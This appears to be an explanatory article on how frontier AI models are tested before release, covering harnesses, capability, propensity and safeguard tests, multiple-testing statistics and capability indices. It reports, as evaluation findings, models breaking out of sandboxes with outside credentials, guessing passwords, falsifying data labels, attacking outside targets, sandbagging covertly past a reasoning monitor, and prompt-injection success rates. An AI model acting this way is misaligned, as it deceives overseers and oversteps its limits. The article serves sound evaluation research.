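# Testing frontier AI models across many capabilities and risks: coverage, cost and who does the work

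## What is tested before a frontier model is released, and with what tools?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the newest versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini. In the weeks before a release, the developer and a few outside organisations test how well the model does useful work, from writing software to answering medical questions. They also look for harm it could cause or help someone cause. The developer uses the results to decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what protections. It then publishes many of them in a system card, a report released with the model. Some of this work is now tied to regulation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 links the company's procedures for assessing risk to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European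 Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

A dimension is a capability or risk that testers measure separately, such as coding, knowledge of biology, or resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's protections. Many dimensions have a test set, or benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

### One test from start to finish

The parts of a test are easiest to see in "capture the flag", a format that comes from hacking competitions. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used it extensively in its first year or so of testing, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which was written before the institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025. For the task, the tester sets up a target computer and hides a "flag" on it, a string of characters that only someone who has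 broken in can read. The prompt is the text that tells the model what the target is, which tools it has, and that it should hand in the flag.

On its own, a language model only reads and writes text, so it needs software called an agent scaffold to run commands on a computer. The scaffold gives the model tools, a memory and a working loop. It passes the model's commands to a terminal, returns the output, handles errors and prompts the model for its next step. For example, the model might list the programs on the target, identify an old web server, try a known attack, get an error message and try a variation. It continues until it submits an answer or uses up its token budget, the cap on how much text it may read and write (a token is a fragment of a word). One complete attempt is called a rollout. A short program called the scorer then compares the model's answer with the real flag and records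 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

A single rollout is weak evidence because the same model can succeed on one try and fail on the next. Testers therefore use many tasks and often run the model on each one several times. For example, 40 tasks with five rollouts each would give 200 pass-or-fail results, and 130 passes would make the score 65%.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test in which Anthropic measured how many of 1,829 already public software vulnerabilities a model could find again. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Anthropic had switched off Opus 5.5's safeguards for the comparison. This matters because a model that refuses a task gets the same zero as one that cannot do it.

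Many tasks have no fixed answer, such as a flag, to check against. For open-ended questions, AISI has experts write a rubric listing what a good answer must contain, and a second language model grades the answers against it. Human experts also score a sample to calibrate the automatic grader. Grading errors remain, which is one reason AISI does not base strong claims on automated tests alone.

### The two meanings of "harness"

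A test harness is the software that starts all these rollouts, applies the same limits to each, keeps the transcripts and calls the scorer. Many developers also use "harness" for the agent scaffold, the software that lets the model act. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 uses the word in both senses, in a section on "Multi-Agent Harnesses", where several agents work on a task together, and in an appendix on the "Test Harness" for a set of coding problems. The distinction matters for any score because a better scaffold can raise what the model achieves, while a change to the test harness, such as a longer time limit or a stricter scorer, alters the conditions of measurement.

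Several test harnesses are free for anyone to use. AISI's Inspect handles prompts, multi-turn conversations and grading by a model. It also comes with agent scaffolds, so one package can contain both kinds of harness. HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), from Stanford University, runs different models on the same test sets under the same conditions and reports several measures besides accuracy. HAL (Holistic Agent Leaderboard), from Princeton University, does comparable work for agents and records what each run cost. The Language Model Evaluation Harness, from the research group EleutherAI, gives researchers a common way to run many academic question sets.

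### What a model can do, what it tends to do, and whether protections hold

A capability test measures the most that a model can do. Before Opus 5.5 was released, the non-profit evaluator METR (2026) had access to it for 10 business days and gave it five tasks, mainly to judge whether the model could dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One task was a constrained version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model in as little time as possible. A high score is evidence of research ability, but not of what the model would do with that ability if left to itself. METR did not try to assess the model's alignment, meaning whether its behaviour fits the intentions of the people responsible for it.

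A propensity test measures what a model does when it has a choice. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep a program away from everything outside it. For most of the tasks, the model had to either break out or give up. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain the drop, since the sandbox was weak and Mythos 5.2 is the strongest of the three at cybersecurity. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, is harder to rule out. Mythos 5.2 said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

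In a safeguard test, people or programs attack a model's protections. Fable 5.1, the version of Anthropic's model for the general public, has classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests in fields such as biology and hacking. Testers inside and outside the company tried to get past them. Anthropic reports no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, but how much this shows depends on how long and how skilfully the testers tried. Protections can also block harmless work, and Anthropic acknowledges that it accepted some of this with Fable 5.1 in exchange for a wider margin of safety. Because a classifier that blocked everything would resist every attack, testers have to count the harmless requests it blocks as well as the dangerous ones it lets through.

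### Which version of the model, and how hard the testers try

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints, throughout its training. Anthropic tests several of them for dangerous capabilities and bases its verdict on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Most scores in its cards come from the final snapshot. Outside testers may have to use a different version. According to the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. This probably makes the test more cautious, but a weaker early version would make it less so.

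Developers also keep a helpful-only version of the model, which lacks safety training and filters. Testers use it to find out what the model could do for someone who had defeated the safeguards. The Opus 5 tests on influence operations show why both versions are needed. The fully trained model continued to refuse such tasks, but testers could not have told from the refusals alone whether it was able to do them. The helpful-only version was far from able to run a covert propaganda campaign by itself.

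Apart from these test versions, Anthropic releases some models in two forms. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos is for organisations that have applied for access. Scores for Mythos are closer to the model's full ability than scores for Fable, which better reflect what ordinary users get.

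Elicitation is testers' term for the work of getting a model to show its full ability. AISI lists five methods: rewording the prompt, adjusting settings such as the randomness of the output, training the model further on similar tasks, breaking its safeguards, and building a better scaffold. With too little elicitation, testers underestimate the model's ability. They can also overestimate it if they tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, so AISI keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and testing.

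### From scores to thresholds

For some dimensions, the developer decides in advance what level of dangerous ability will trigger stronger protections. This level is called a capability threshold. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which concerns new weapons, if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as a CB-1 model and therefore protects it with classifiers, access controls, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and security against theft of the model. It judged that Opus 5 does not reach CB-2.

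No single score settles whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic writes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model has passed CB-1, and it classed Opus 5 partly by comparing it with weaker models that it had already treated as past that threshold. AISI had the stricter ambition of attaching a set of tests to each threshold and defining beforehand which results would count as crossing it. By that standard, thezvi has a fair complaint about the November 2026 card for Mythos 5.2. He agrees that the model is below CB-2 but wants to know what higher number would have changed the verdict. As long as developers leave that open, outsiders can check the scores but must largely trust the developers' verdict.

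### The contents of one system card

The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, gives a good idea of how broad this testing is. It covers seven areas, and the table shows how many pages each one fills and how many test sets the contents page lists for it.

| Area | What testers examine | Pages | Named test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Help with chemical and biological weapons; ability to do AI research; risk from misaligned behaviour | 31 | 3 |
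| Cyber | Finding and exploiting software flaws; strength of the classifiers | 14 | 4 |
| Safeguards and harmlessness | Replies to harmful requests; child safety; mental health; political bias | 18 | 1 |
| Agentic safety | Misuse of coding and computer-use agents; malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads | 13 | 0 |
| Alignment | Honesty, obedience to limits, covert behaviour, ability to evade monitoring | 49 | 3 |
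| Model welfare | The model's apparent preferences and distress, in case it has interests that matter morally | 27 | 0 |
| Capabilities | Coding, mathematics, science, search, office work, health, languages | 40 | 35 |

That makes 46 named test sets, counting named variants separately and counting a test set that returns in a multi-agent form only once. The number of tests is higher, because many are described but not named, such as the conversations about self-harm or eating disorders. The same method gives 49 for the Opus 5 card of 24 July, and only 40 names appear on both contents pages. In less than six weeks, nine had been dropped, including SWE-bench Verified (coding) and BrowseComp (web search), and six had been added, so a reader tracking progress across cards loses some of the comparisons each time. The seven areas are more stable, and the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)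 for Opus 5.5, three weeks later, again begins with catastrophic risks and cyber and then covers harmful requests and agents.

An area can get a lot of attention even if it has few named test sets. Alignment has only three, but it takes up a quarter of the pages in the table. The main tool for testing it is an automated behavioural audit, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes as a suite of thousands of simulated scenarios. Anthropic also reviews training data, analyses the model's internal workings and monitors its own staff's use of the model. In the outputs it monitored, Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks less than 0.01% of the time.

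Anthropic ran most of the tests for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, and outside testers added assessments in particular areas. For other developers' models, it mostly used scores published by those developers or by public leaderboards. The scores in a comparison may therefore come from runs with different scaffolds and token budgets.

Some of the evidence on catastrophic risk comes from people working with the model. AISI distinguishes expert red teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand, from human uplift studies, which compare people using the model with people using only ordinary tools such as internet search. Both are slow, and Anthropic may leave out uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier. According to the passages of the Mythos 5.2 card that thezvi quotes, participants worked with the model on one scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria)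 and another about rare earths. Of the 16 people in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These are estimates and opinions, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison with a control group. A test harness cannot produce them, because someone has to recruit the specialists and other specialists have to read what they write.

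## Why is testing many dimensions at once harder than testing each one alone?

A team that tests one dimension can choose the model version, scaffold, number of attempts and statistic that suit its question. Testing fifty dimensions means making those choices fifty times for one model, often while it is still in training, and a choice that helps one test can spoil another.

### Settings multiply

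Every score depends on the settings used in the test. Suppose a developer wants to run 50 test sets on 3 snapshots of a model, at 3 levels of reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers) and with 2 agent scaffolds, repeating each combination 5 times. That makes 50 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 4,500 runs through a full test set. If each set has 100 tasks, the total is 450,000 rollouts, and a fourth snapshot would add another 150,000.

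Even one test can take a lot of machine time. Anthropic measured how well Opus 5 predicts whether altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble. The model made eight attempts under each of five conditions, which differed in the data and software available to it. Each attempt could run for up to 24 hours on a graphics processor, so the 40 attempts could take up to 960 processor-hours.

A setting such as longer thinking may raise a model's score on one test and lower it on another, so a developer that saves work by measuring its effect only once risks missing the worst result. Anthropic's published results on prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads, are an example. In coding tasks, attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts when the model could think first and 17.44% when it could not. In a web browser, they succeeded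 in 31.5% of attempts with thinking and 17.8% without. The two tests also used different attackers and scenarios, which may have contributed to the reversal. But a tester who saw the coding results and then tested the browser only without thinking would have measured 17.8% and missed the 31.5%.

### Different questions need different statistics

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 10 of 1,000 attempts. In a capability test, this shows that the model can do it, and the 990 failures matter little. In a propensity test, the result is a frequency of 1% under the test conditions. In a safeguard test, each attempt is an attack, and testers want to know how likely an attacker is to get through by trying repeatedly.

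If each attack independently succeeds with probability p, all k attacks fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1%, an attacker has a 14% chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts and an 87% chance in 200.

| Kind of test | Result that testers need | Suitable conditions | What a plain average can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The most the model can achieve | Safeguards off, strong scaffold, generous token budget | Rare successes that prove the ability exists |
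| Propensity | How often a behaviour occurs | Tasks that resemble real use | Large differences between types of task or instruction |
| Safeguard | The worst case under repeated attack | Protections on, skilled attackers, many attempts | A few scenarios in which attacks keep succeeding |

A rollout made for one kind of test is rarely much use for another, because the conditions differ. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the flagship model released in September, has examples of all three kinds. In ExploitBench, one of its capability tests, the model has to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. It gets full credit for a flaw if at least one of five attempts gets its own code running on the target. In SRE-Bench, which tests the analysis of software without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the challenges at least once in four tries, compared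 with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still treats its capability results as a lower bound, because better elicitation might bring out more.

To estimate propensity, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent, kept the earlier conversation fixed, and had Astra and Sol each produce a new final turn. A monitoring model flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra (0.063%) and 73 times for Sol (0.135%). With only 1,000 tasks, the expected counts would have been about 0.6 and 1.4, too few to tell the models apart. The card also reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. In 100 runs, Apollo would most likely have seen no cases.

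A measured frequency also applies only to the conditions of the test. In another test in the OpenAI card, AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to be on by accident. When the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra took malicious actions outside the exercise, such as attacking public software projects, in 60 of 499 samples. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

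### Safeguards under repeated attack

For a safeguard test, OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that specialises in attacks on AI systems and collects them through public competitions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply.

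Astra faced 1,810 attacks selected from competitions held in early 2026, which covered coding, computer use and other tools. Averaged over the scenarios, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Dziemian and colleagues regard their competition's results as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to this type of attack, because participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers seldom know that much. The Astra test was lenient in another respect, because its attacks came from a fixed collection, and an attacker who adapted to Astra's replies might do better.

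The result is also hard to compare with those in other cards. On a different set of 1,130 attacks, Anthropic reports 20.0% for Sol within 15 attempts and 2.0% for Opus 5. Because the attacks differ, that 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% don't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust.

The formula doesn't fit Sol's figures in the same card. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every scenario were equally weak, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.969^15 = 38%, nearly twice the measured 20.0%. This is probably because attempts succeed repeatedly in a few scenarios and fail in most others.

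Anthropic shows this more directly with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which made 200 attempts at each scenario. Against Opus 5 with thinking, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in coding and 0.54% in computer use, where the model operates a screen. But it succeeded at least once in 13 of the 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of the 14 computer-use scenarios. A tester who looked only at the average success rate per attempt would think the model equally safe in both. Comparisons between developers need further care because Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

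### Dimensions interfere with one another

Safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and many questions in a biology capability test resemble such requests. The test therefore reveals less about the model's abilities as the training becomes more effective. One of OpenAI's tests of Astra has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the laboratory know-how that people usually gain only through experience. Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% threshold that OpenAI took from the experts' most common answers. When OpenAI counted every refusal and every deliberately incomplete answer as a success, the score rose to 90.00%.

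Those scores correspond to 38 correct answers, 16 refusals or incomplete answers, and 6 errors out of 60 questions. If Astra had tried to answer the 16, it would have got between 38 and 54 questions right in total. The adjusted score is an upper bound because it assumes all 16 would have been correct. Random guessing among the four options would have added about 4 correct answers and brought the score to 70%. Astra would have needed to answer 10 of the 16 correctly to reach the threshold.

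SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, also tested Astra but, according to the OpenAI card, left refused questions out of the calculation. On the 60 questions above, that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. This is an estimate, not a limit, and it assumes that the model would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others. That assumption fails if the refused questions are also the hardest.

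The choice of method can even change which model ranks higher. On 322 virology questions from SecureBio, OpenAI reports a score of 55.78% for Astra, or 63.11% if refusals count as successes. Anthropic reports 59% for Opus 5 on what appears to be the same test, since both companies cite an expert average of 22.1%. Anthropic's figure is the highest score from several versions of the model, including a helpful-only one. Astra therefore ranks below Opus 5 without the refusal adjustment and above it with the adjustment, but neither of OpenAI's methods matches Anthropic's.

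Counting refusals as successes is cautious, but it makes progress hard to track. A model that refused every question would score 100%, so the adjusted score can rise without any gain in knowledge. OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some of Astra's biology scores mostly to safety training. The bound also accounts only for refusals. Better elicitation might turn some wrong answers into right ones, and a model might give wrong answers on purpose, which is called sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on another set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag covertly when told to, but not that it does so unprompted.

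A helpful-only version of a model avoids most refusals, but removing safety training also changes the model in other ways. In a test of how mutations affect a human protein, OpenAI measured 0.40 for Astra and 0.35 for a helpful-only version. In a test of which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version scored 0.45. Testers who want the higher score on each test have to run both versions, which doubles the number of runs.

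A result on one dimension can also be misleading without results on others. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol. But it allowed only 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%, and a team that tested refusals alone would have seen only the improvement. Monitoring results are even easier to misread. OpenAI gave both models ordinary work with a secret side task, and at high reasoning effort a monitor that saw only their actions caught Astra more often than Sol. OpenAI found that this was because Astra was worse at hiding the confidential figures it was passing on, not because it was more transparent.

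### Many tests produce false alarms

Suppose a new model is no more dangerous than the last one on any of 100 independent tests, but each test has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm by showing a significant increase anyway. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95^100 = 99.4%, and the expected number is five. Real tests are not fully independent, because they share a model and often a grader. If their errors tend to occur together, the chance of at least one false alarm falls, but the expected number is still five.

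The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Each of the 100 tests then raises an alarm only if chance alone would produce a result at least that extreme less than 0.05% of the time. This keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

Correcting for the number of tests makes testers miss more real dangers. If an uncorrected test would catch a given increase in risk 80% of the time, the corrected test would catch it only 21% of the time, assuming the test looks only for increases and its errors are normally distributed. Testers would need nearly three times as many samples to get back to 80%.

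A milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the share of alarms that are false rather than the chance of any false alarm. Testers rank the 100 results from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that chance alone would give a result at least as extreme. If they can accept one false alarm in ten, they compare the first p-value with 0.1%, the second with 0.2%, and so on. The last result within its limit counts as an alarm, as does every result ranked before it. For example, if ten results have p-values below 1%, all ten count, and testers should expect about one of them to be false.

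Another option is to repeat only the tests that raised an alarm, using fresh rollouts. Of the five false alarms, 0.25 would recur on average. But a real danger has to be detected in both runs, and if each run detects it 80% of the time, both do so only 64% of the time.

The best remedy depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Missing a real increase in a model's ability to help with biological weapons could be far worse than spending a week on a false alarm. For such risks, it makes sense to leave the tests uncorrected and investigate every alarm, and to reserve corrections for tables with dozens of ordinary comparisons.

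Even a simple ranking can make noise look like a real difference. Anthropic acknowledges that it marks the best and second-best scores in many of its tables without accounting for the margin of error. In simulated conversations about elections, five Claude models scored between 88% and 93%, with margins of error of 4 to 6 points, so their order means little. In computer-use tests with thinking turned off, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.43% of the time with an extra safeguard and 0.39% without it. The difference was a single success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic says it cannot distinguish from noise.

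Picking the highest of several scores creates a related bias. If three snapshots are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the highest will be about 2.5 points above the true value on average. Anthropic deliberately reports the highest score in its biology tests to estimate the most the model can do. One of these scores for Opus 5 was 0.802, just above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable capability, and chance could easily explain the difference. Overestimating is the safer error when judging whether a model is dangerous, but it makes a comparison between two models unfair if testers ran fewer snapshots of one of them.

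### The model changes while testers work

Developers keep training a model during the weeks of testing, so an early result may describe a snapshot that they never release. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5's biological weapons risk rests partly on such a result. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on automated tests, but Anthropic judged it less capable, partly because of an experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. Opus 5 got stuck checking its own work in both of its runs. It delivered 17 unranked designs in one and nothing in the other.

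Both of those runs used an early snapshot of Opus 5. Internal users of Opus 5 snapshots also complained that the model kept rechecking its answers, which makes the finding more credible. Still, one run of Mythos 5 and two of that early snapshot are weak evidence about how the released model would perform.

A model's behaviour can change along with its skills. During one evaluation, an intermediate snapshot of Opus 5 accidentally lost its login to a service and tried to regain access by guessing common passwords. Anthropic includes the case in its card, but the case does not show how often the final version would do the same. OpenAI found that Astra's ability to control what appears in its written reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. An early test of whether monitors could rely on that reasoning would have been too optimistic.

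Outside testers face the same problem. Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Astra, and SecureBio used pre-release checkpoints. Because testing time is short, they may be unable to start again when a newer snapshot arrives. Comparison models can also change. OpenAI warns that its figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it originally launched.

Testing itself causes some of the changes. When OpenAI searched for new jailbreaks, it found some that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and it added protections against them. A fix like this can affect other dimensions, just as stronger refusals in biology can block harmless questions, so in principle developers should repeat all the tests after every fix. They can repeat automated tests on the final snapshot, but they can seldom repeat a study that needs human experts. A reasonable compromise is to run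 a small, fixed selection of tests from every dimension on each new snapshot. If a score changes by more than its margin of error, testers know which older results to check again.

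## What does it mean for one harness to measure progress on many frontiers?

Once a test harness has run tests from every dimension, testers can report one score per dimension (a profile) or combine the scores into one number (an index). A profile shows where a model has improved or got worse. An index makes it easier to rank models and follow progress over the years, but someone first has to decide how much each dimension counts.

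HELM was an early large-scale attempt at a profile. Before it was published in 2022, the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, such as answering questions or summarising news. HELM tested 30 models and raised that figure to 96%. The aim was to measure seven things in each scenario: accuracy, calibration (whether a model is right as often as its confidence implies), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. HELM covered 87.5% of the 112 combinations of scenario and measure, which gives about 98 results per model.

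A profile that large seldom shows a clear winner. Suppose one model is truly better than another on all 50 dimensions of a test programme and has a 95% chance of scoring higher on each. If the errors are independent, it will score higher on all 50 only about 8% of the time (0.95^50). The rest of the time, readers would see a mixed result and need a rule for weighing the dimensions against each other.

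### Weights can decide the ranking

An index provides such a rule. Suppose model A scores 90 in coding and 40 in biology, while model B scores 70 and 65. With equal weights, B leads by 67.5 to 65. If coding counts double, A leads by 73.3 to 68.3. A leads whenever coding makes up more than 5/9 of the total weight, because its 20-point lead in coding then outweighs its 25-point deficit in biology.

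Sometimes nobody deliberately chooses an index's weights. An index that averages two coding test sets and one biology set gives coding twice the weight of biology. Of the 46 named test sets in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 35 are in the capabilities section. A plain average of all 46 would give that section 76% of the weight and leave 24% for catastrophic risks, cyber, safeguards and alignment combined.

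Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, publishes an Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index combines nine test sets in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports that Mistral Large 4, a model from the French company Mistral, scored 40.6 in knowledge work, 18.9 in coding, 13.0 in science and 31.7 in general on version 5.0. Its total score of 26.0 doesn't show how much these results differ.

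In version 4.3, from September 2026, Artificial Analysis weighted agents at 30%, coding at 20%, general at 30% and scientific reasoning at 20%. If knowledge work takes the place of agents, Mistral Large 4's four scores would total 28.1 with the older weights, two points higher with no change in the model. This is only an illustration, because the company also replaces test sets between versions. Version 4.3, for example, replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, with the harder Terminal-Bench 4.0. Totals from different versions are therefore not comparable.

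No single set of weights suits every purpose. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, which weight each capability by how often it comes up in that field's work. The finance index gives 30% to multi-step office tasks and 25% to business knowledge. A bank and a hospital using these indices could both be right to judge the same two models differently.

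In a note on measures of ability, METR tentatively suggests that an overall pass rate may be enough if either every task is equally valuable or the tasks have the same order of difficulty for every model. In the second case, a model with a higher total solves every task that a lower-scoring model solves, so no choice of weights could reverse their ranking. Models A and B don't meet the second condition, because each leads in one subject.

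### How the Epoch index puts different tests on one scale

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, makes an assumption close to METR's second condition. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats a model's results as the product of one underlying ability, and an Epoch AI overview lists 41 test sets used in the index. Test sets saturate and testers replace them, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no test in common. The index is meant to make such models comparable, which a plain average cannot do.

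The method comes from educational testing and is called item response theory. Its basic formula gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. The slope a determines how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty, and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a slope of 1, the chance is 27% for a model one unit below the difficulty, 73% for one a unit above, and 88% for one two units above.

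*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, applies this formula to whole test sets because developers often don't publish results for individual questions. P then stands for a model's average score on a test set, and each set has a single difficulty and slope.

A small example shows how models that took different tests can be placed on one scale. Model X has taken only an easy test, model Z has taken only a hard one, and both scored 73%. Model Y has taken both and scored 88% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, Y's ability is two units above the difficulty of the easy test and one unit below that of the hard test, so the hard test is three units harder. With the easy test's difficulty set at 0, X is at 1, Y at 2 and Z at 4. The formula also predicts the missing scores, 12% for X on the hard test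 and 98% for Z on the easy one.

In reality the slopes are unknown too, so the calculation needs many models like Y. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 test sets, about a fifth of all possible combinations, and left out models with results on three or fewer sets. Their program adjusts the abilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed them for the public index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It recalculates everything when new results arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

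This method derives each test's weight from its curve, so nobody sets the weights by hand. A small gain in ability raises a score at a rate of a × P × (1 − P), which is 0.25a at a score of 50% and 0.0099a at 99%, about 25 times lower. A saturated test therefore has little influence on the estimated ability of the strongest models, and testers can use the same property to find questions they can drop. The choice of tests still matters. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one test set into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, and that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

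The ECI also depends on more than one test harness. Epoch AI runs some tests itself under consistent conditions and takes other scores from developers and public leaderboards, where models may have used different agent scaffolds. The HELM team got comparable results by running every model itself. Epoch AI accepts some variation in conditions so that it can cover many more models and a much longer period.

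Users can translate an ECI value back into expected test scores. In the data Epoch AI publishes with the index, GPT-5 mini at medium reasoning effort has an ECI of about 142. It scored 78% on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American school mathematics contest, and 19% on the much harder FrontierMath. One ECI value can account for both scores because the tests differ in difficulty.

According to Epoch AI, a gain of 10 points should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes such readings, arguing that the modelling assumptions determine the intervals. The same is true of IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. This objection hardly affects rankings, because stretching part of a scale leaves the order unchanged. It's more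 serious for claims that progress is speeding up, since those depend on the size of the steps.

### Measuring ability in human working time

METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, human working time. METR first establishes how long each task takes a skilled person, then runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. The approach resembles item response theory, with human working time as the measure of difficulty.

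Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists values from METR's data file as it stood on 6 October 2026. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Release | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

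Even here, the apparent rate of progress depends on the success rate chosen. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled at 50% success but grew by only 6% at 80%. Someone who wants to know whether a model can ever do a day's work would look at the 50% horizon, but someone who plans to leave it unsupervised would care more about the 80% horizon. The uncertainty intervals are also so wide that the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

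The latest update logged on METR's page at that time was from 8 May. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may take some time to measure new models and may skip some altogether. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that Opus 4.6 has a 50% chance of completing each 12-hour job. According to METR's note, that kind of prediction would work if a model's horizon were stable across different kinds of task.

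METR faces the same difficulty as Artificial Analysis when it replaces its tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a new task collection and moved from its own test harness, Vivaria, to AISI's Inspect. It re-estimated the horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier. It could not include them all, partly because some were no longer available. The new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals, which suggests that the two changes together did not distort the trend much, though the check doesn't separate the effect of the tasks from that of the harness.

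The time horizon and Epoch's measure of ability agree fairly well. In Ho and colleagues' straight-line fit, their ability values accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individual test sets with enough data accounted for a median of 62%. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon. A composite of mostly short questions could hardly predict performance on long tasks this well if the two depended on unrelated abilities.

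### How far do abilities rise together?

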